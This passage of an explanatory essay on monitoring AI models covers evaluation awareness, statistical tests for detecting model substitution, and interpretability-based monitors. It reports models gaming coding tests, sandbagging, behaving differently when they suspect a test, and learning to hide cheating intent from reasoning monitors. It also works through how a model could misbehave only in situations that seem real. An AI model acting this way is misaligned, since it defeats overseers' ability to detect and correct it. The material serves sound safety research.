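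These figures depend partly on which model appears in the transcript, which accounted for 11% of the variation in the answers. Every model rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, whatever the setting. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. But this assumes that the model answers honestly, and a model could sandbag on this test too, to hide its awareness.

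Probes avoid that problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that how well a model recognises tests can be a poor guide to how differently it behaves in them.

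Unprompted awareness of being tested is becoming common. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. At a very high reasoning setting, the model mentioned in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, it did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

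A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. According to Li and colleagues, models that don't write out their reasoning express suspicion of a test less than 1% of the time, though they don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of it.

### When a test is no longer a sample

Testers normally treat behaviour in tests as a sample of behaviour in use. Suppose a model does something harmful at rate u when it believes the situation is real and at rate v when it believes it is in a test. Suppose also that it takes a share a of tests, and a share b of real situations, for tests. The harmful rate in use is then higher than the rate in tests by

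$$(a - b)(u - v).$$

The number of tests does not appear in this formula, so running more tests would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. If u is 2%, v is zero, and the model recognises 95% of tests but mistakes only 1% of real situations for tests, then 10,000 tests will produce about 10 harmful actions. The tester will conclude that the rate is 0.1%, give or take 0.03 percentage points, but the rate in use is almost 2%.

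Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes the situation isn't real may do things it would avoid in use, so v can be larger than u.

The model can exploit the difference between tests and real use without recognising tests reliably. Suppose it scores 0.89, the highest that Li and colleagues measured, and for simplicity that its suspicion follows a bell curve in both settings. A cautious model could in effect run its own detector with a false-positive rate of 1%, misbehaving only when a situation seemed more real than 99% of tests do. It would then misbehave in about 28% of real situations.

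The gap closes if a equals b, meaning the model can't tell tests from real use. The locked toilet door in Melilla worked this way, because Shevchenko had no reason to think it was a test. OpenAI tried something similar by having GPT-6 Astra continue 54,218 real internal coding tasks, with another model simulating the tools. A judge comparing each continuation with the original picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

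Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving out every task in which either model voiced suspicion changed this reduction only to about 57%, so voiced awareness does not explain the improvement, though silent awareness might. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison and finds that Beam voiced suspicion about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. The exception was tests of attempts to get around its safeguards. The report likewise warns that a model that voices no suspicion may still be aware of being tested.

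Making tests more realistic can't always keep models from suspecting them. UK AISI notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model given such a task therefore has good reason to suspect a test.

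## Statistical tests on the outputs of AI models

If a model may behave differently in tests, a monitor can check whether its ordinary outputs still come from the same distribution as before. Customers who pay to use AI models face a similar problem. They send text to an *API* (the interface through which programs use a model) and get text back, without seeing which model wrote it. The provider could save money by answering with a smaller model, or by *quantising* the one the customer is paying for, which means storing its weights less precisely. If the model is openly published, like Llama, the customer can run a genuine copy and compare the outputs, which makes this problem easier than catching a dishonest model.

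### A distance between two collections of text

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the number of possible 50-token answers has 256 digits. Even an honest provider will rarely return the same paragraph twice, so identical answers are too rare for a test to count. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two texts are. Its kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If every word is one token, "The cat sat down" and "The cat ran off" agree at two positions, so their similarity is 2.

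Let P be the reference model's distribution and Q the suspect's. The monitor calculates the average similarity between two answers from P, between two answers from Q, and between one answer from each. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal in the long run. If they differ, answers from different models tend to be less alike than answers from the same model. The squared distance, called the *maximum mean discrepancy* or MMD, is

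$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)],$$

where x and x′ come from P, y and y′ come from Q, and k is the kernel.

Suppose two models output only "yes" or "no". The reference model outputs "yes" 60% of the time and the suspect model 50%. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two suspect answers with probability 0.50, and a reference answer and a suspect answer with probability 0.50. The squared distance is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02, which is the squared difference in the probability of "yes" (0.1²) plus the same for "no". For longer answers, the squared distance under this kernel is the sum of these squared differences over all positions.

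The distance between two random samples is rarely exactly zero, so the monitor has to know how large it can get by chance. One way to estimate this is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups, and calculate the distance between the groups. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the original distance.

Like chess totals, the kernel can miss some differences. For example, if P answers "left left" or "right right", each half the time, and Q picks both words independently at random, each position is "left" half the time under both models. The distance is therefore zero, although Q answers "left right" a quarter of the time and P never does. A kernel that counts only identical answers would detect the difference, but a small sample of long texts may contain no identical answers. This problem does not arise when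 there are only a few possible outputs. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an AI agent's choice of tool in a fixed set of situations, and counts two runs as similar only if they made the same choice in the same situation. With enough samples, this test will detect any difference in how often the agent picks each tool.

### How well the test works

Gao and colleagues gave each model 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in five languages and collected 250 answers, an average of ten per prompt. The test, set to allow a false-positive rate of 5%, had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It was much weaker against the mildest form of quantisation.

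The test could also detect further training. After one pass through 1,000 examples, it detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts still came from Wikipedia. In comparisons among 13 models, it detected the replacement of one model with another in every trial, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models from nine companies. To limit false positives, they used a stricter 1% level and accepted a match with either of two standard precisions. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed a provider only if at least half of these tests rejected it. Even so, 11 of the 31 failed, including all of Perplexity's. One of Perplexity's versions was about as far from the genuine Llama as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and its answers were unusually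 repetitive. That could come from a changed sampling setting as easily as from a different model. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies that passed. The paper discloses this and notes that no provider saw the results before publication.)

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had much less success with the same test. Its power stayed below 20% for the smaller models in their study, and was usually near 5%, even when every answer came from a quantised model. Both groups used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers, so the results are hard to reconcile. The test's power evidently depends a good deal on the model and the details of the setup.

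Other methods that use only text also did poorly at detecting quantisation. Classifiers that tell model families apart with about 98% accuracy scored close to 50%, no better than guessing, when distinguishing models from their quantised copies. Quantisation also barely changed Qwen2-72B's score on a general-knowledge test, which was 82.2% at full precision and 82.0% afterwards. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family, and the provider can override the answer with a hidden instruction.

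### When only some of the answers change

A provider can also send most queries to the genuine model and only a share ε to a substitute R, which gives

$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R.$$

The average of any quantity the monitor measures then moves only ε times as far as it would under full substitution. The random error in an average over n answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To keep the shift equally large compared with the error, n has to grow in proportion to 1/ε², as it did for selective engine use in chess. Starting from the 250 answers that Gao and colleagues needed for a full substitution gives

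| Share of answers substituted | Answers needed for the same power |
|---|---|
| 100% | 250 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 6,250 |
| 10% | 25,000 |
| 1% | 2.5 million |

Cai and colleagues tried this with quantised copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-positive rate, so it was as likely to flag an honest provider as a dishonest one.

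An AI monitor can collect more data cheaply, whereas a chess monitor would have to wait years for more games. The 250 answers cost at most $0.14 in 2024, so 2.5 million would have cost about $1,400. Getting an accurate enough reference is harder. If only 1% of the answers are substituted, the shift is one hundredth as large as a full substitution would cause, and legitimate differences in software may cause a larger one.

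The 1/ε² rule applies when each substituted answer looks much like a genuine one. If a monitor can recognise a bad output without comparing it to others, it needs to see only one. When 1% of outputs are bad, checking about 300 gives the monitor a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad output.

No sample size helps if the provider can recognise an audit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known test questions, answers the matching ones with the genuine model, and answers the rest with a cheaper one. The monitor then sees ε = 0. Repeated prompts could also reveal the audit, and Gao's test needs them because it compares only answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that doesn't repeat prompts to the provider. For each prompt, the monitor takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from its own copy of the genuine model,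 then ranks the provider's answer among them by probability. If both models are the same, all ranks are equally likely. The test requires the monitor to have access to its own copy's probabilities.

### Honest changes that set off the alarm

A test that rejects P = Q shows only that the outputs differ. Cai and colleagues point out that the same model can produce clearly different text when reputable providers run it with different software. When they set two models to always choose the most probable token, none of 100 answers from outside providers exactly matched the answer from their own copy. With enough samples, a test for exact equality will flag such a provider, just as a chess test eventually flags an honest player whose rating is slightly too low.

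*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to separate substitution from harmless changes. It estimates the share of answers that come from another model and flags the provider if the estimate is high. These are its results with a sample size of 80 when every answer had changed in the same way:

| What changed | Estimated share | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature (randomness setting) | 0.04 | 8% |
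| Temperature of zero | 0.30 | 60% |
| Different reasoning effort | 0.14 | 61% |
| Different model | 0.53 | 78% |

The audit handles a small change in temperature well. But it flagged a change in reasoning effort 61% of the time, so a flag is only 1.3 times as likely when the provider has replaced the model as when it has innocently changed the reasoning effort. The audit also underestimates the share, giving 0.53 when the provider had replaced the model completely.

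Providers can choose to offer better evidence. Some APIs return the probability of each token along with the text, and Cai and colleagues found these probabilities much more sensitive to a change of model, although software and hardware affect them too. A provider could also share its *sampling seed*, the number that fixes the model's random choices. The customer could then rerun the calculation and check answers one by one, which would make a substitute model that wrote 1% of them much easier to find. Special hardware can also certify which weights and program produced an answer. In one trial by Cai and colleagues, this reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3%.

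Certified hardware proves that the provider has not substituted another model, using evidence the provider does not control. But a developer who worries about sandbagging already knows which model is running and wants to know whether it is behaving honestly.

### Tests that run as long as the model does

A developer usually wants to keep checking a model after its release, and e-values allow this without a growing false-positive rate. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), a baseline model and a newer version get the same stream of prompts. A program scores each answer for some behaviour, such as toxic language, and a small neural network bets on how the two models' scores will differ. For a false-positive limit of 1%, the alarm again goes off when the fortune reaches 100. The monitor also chooses a tolerance, the largest difference in behaviour it will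 accept. The 1% limit then applies to every version within the tolerance, so a small, innocent difference is unlikely to trigger the alarm however long the test runs.

Newer work applies the same idea to models that predict risks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities still match what happens, with the same lasting limit on false alarms. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) builds a monthly e-value for loan predictions that is unaffected by changes in the overall default rate. It should raise an alarm when a model no longer picks out the riskiest loans, but not when a recession makes all loans riskier. A monitor of AI agents could use a similar test, because users may give an agent harder tasks one month than the next.

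These guarantees require a trusted baseline or a level of risk fixed in advance. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) notes that most such methods need the fixed risk level. The loan and forecasting monitors also need data on actual outcomes, which is easy to get for an unpaid loan but often impossible to get for an agent's advice. The guarantees limit only false alarms, so the test may still miss a model that confines its misbehaviour to things the score doesn't measure.

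Even a test that works may be too slow to prevent harm. Suppose the developer accepts 1 harmful output in 1,000, but the model produces 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio is 10 for each harmful output and 0.991 for each harmless one. The product of these ratios takes about 330 outputs to reach 100, and by then the model has caused harm about three times.

### Chess and AI monitoring compared

In chess, three assisted moves before an alarm would be no disaster. Here is how the two settings differ:

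| | Chess player | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest comparison | thousands of players with the same rating | an older or smaller model, which may not be honest either |
| Stronger reference | an engine about 800 points above the best human | often none for the newest models |
| Task | the same game every time | changes with every user |
| Violation | outside help, whatever the move | often a matter of judgement |
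| Worst result of one output | a lost game | possibly serious, irreversible harm |
| Repeating a situation | not possible, because the player remembers | thousands of independent runs |
| Internal evidence | none | the model's internal activity |

The AI monitor's biggest problem is the lack of a known honest population to compare against. An older version of the model can serve as P, but every update is meant to change the output distribution, and the MMD test can detect the effects of very small amounts of training. A flag then shows only that the new version differs from the old one, which the developer already knew. If the older version was also deliberately underperforming, even a perfect match would not show that the new version is honest.

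The lack of a stronger reference matters most when the work is hard to check. A chess engine can evaluate a grandmaster's move in seconds, but a monitor weaker than the model may not be able to tell whether a research plan is the model's best effort, or whether strange code is a mistake or a back door. It can still check work with easily verified results, such as a program that must pass certain tests.

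Reruns make up for some of this. The developer can give a model the same task 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times with one detail changed, such as an added note that nobody will review the work. If the model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of the runs without the note and 3% of the runs with it, the difference is 3.2 standard deviations. The runs without the note replace the honest population as the baseline, so the developer doesn't need a rating or an engine. A chess arbiter can't make this comparison by having a player face the same position again without a phone. The comparison fails if the model detects that the note is false, and an agent's task may be hard to recreate because its actions have changed files or websites.

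A monitor can also give the same task to several copies of a model and look for disagreements. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the copies have the same weights and will often share a fault. If each copy independently hides an error 90% of the time, three copies will all hide it about 73% of the time.

The random checks used in the inspection game also work well for monitoring AI agents. If a developer closely reviews a random 1% of an agent's actions, an agent that misbehaves 300 times has only a 5% chance of escaping every review. But an agent that misbehaves once has a 99% chance of escaping, and one action may be enough to cause the harm. A chess federation can rely partly on deterrence because players could lose their careers, but it is unclear whether anything similar would deter a model. The developer therefore needs to check dangerous actions before they take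 effect instead of sampling the record afterwards.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The last row of the table may be the AI monitor's greatest advantage. Besides the probes described in the previous section, developers now have tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns the numbers that represent the model's internal state into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the internal state.

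During checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Output tests would have missed these cases. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team expects monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning to become less effective, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on models' internal activity,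 which can catch problems that other monitors miss, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An unreliable monitor can still be useful. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and an internal monitor catches 40% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise 40 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so an alarm from it is not enough reason to shut the agent down. But adding it to an output monitor that catches 80% of the harmful actions would cut the number missed from 20 to 12, provided the two monitors' misses are statistically independent.

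Someone has to deal with the false alarms that these tests produce. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that runs from internal probes, to a model that reviews the activity, to an agent that investigates it, and then to a human response. Chess organisers similarly use a quick screening to decide which games to test fully. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions more generally that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

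### Training on the monitor's score

A developer who has a monitor may want to use it in training by penalising the model for every output the monitor flags. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by misbehaving in a way the monitor doesn't detect, and training rewards both equally.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 of 100 tasks, and a monitor detects eight of them. After training with penalties, the model behaves properly on four of those eight and hides its misbehaviour on the other four. It now misbehaves on six tasks, and the monitor detects none. Training has prevented four cases of misbehaviour, but the developer, who previously knew about a serious problem, now sees no sign of one.

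A chess cheat risks a ban with every attempt to learn a detector's limits. A model in training can make millions of attempts, and the training procedure adjusts it after each batch. The model can learn to evade a monitor this way without knowing that the monitor exists or intending to deceive it. The sandbagger Cedar's convincing mistakes also came from its training, not from a plan of its own.

In the main experiment, reported in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied OpenAI models that cheated on programming tasks, for example by getting the tests to pass without doing the work. A weaker model that read their written reasoning detected the cheating far better than one that saw only their actions and outputs. When Baker and colleagues used the reasoning monitor's verdicts in training, the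 models at first cheated less. With more training, they kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models.

OpenAI later graded its models' written reasoning by accident in some training runs. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT stands for chain of thought, and RL for reinforcement learning) reports that the company found no clear loss in how well it could monitor the models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects such a loss if training puts enough pressure on the reasoning, and still aims to avoid grading it.

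The AI safety organisation Redwood Research thinks this evidence does not rule out real damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a hypothetical model that mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of its reasoning. The faulty grader was used on 1.5% of the runs for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it would have graded a mention of the goal about once in 67,000 runs. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Over ten million training runs, the model would still have 150 chances to learn not to mention the goal. If it did learn this, the rest of its reasoning and its overall monitorability score would look the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence against a rare effect, though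 it is good evidence against a large one.

There are good reasons to train a model on a monitor's findings. A developer who sees a model cheating can hardly release it unchanged, and any fix requires some way of recognising the cheating. Early results from Baker and colleagues suggest that light training reduces misbehaviour. If a monitor checks something the model can't fake, such as whether a program really works, the model has little to hide, so training on the result does little harm.

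The case against training on monitoring signals is strongest for a model's written reasoning and internal activity. These signals are useful because training has not yet shaped them to pass a monitor, and a developer who spoils them may have no substitute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on them *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Developers who train on these signals may stop seeing misbehaviour, which is worse than having to find another way to fix misbehaviour they can see.

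Developers can also use a monitor's findings in ways that put much less pressure on a model to evade the monitor. They can look for the cause of the misbehaviour, such as a programming test that rewards cheating, and fix it. They can also train several versions in different ways and keep the one with the fewest flags. Choosing the best of ten versions lets the monitor's score contribute at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to the result, far less than a penalty on millions of individual outputs. But the pressure adds up if developers keep trying new versions until one passes, so it makes sense to keep another monitor, based on different evidence, out of both training and selection.
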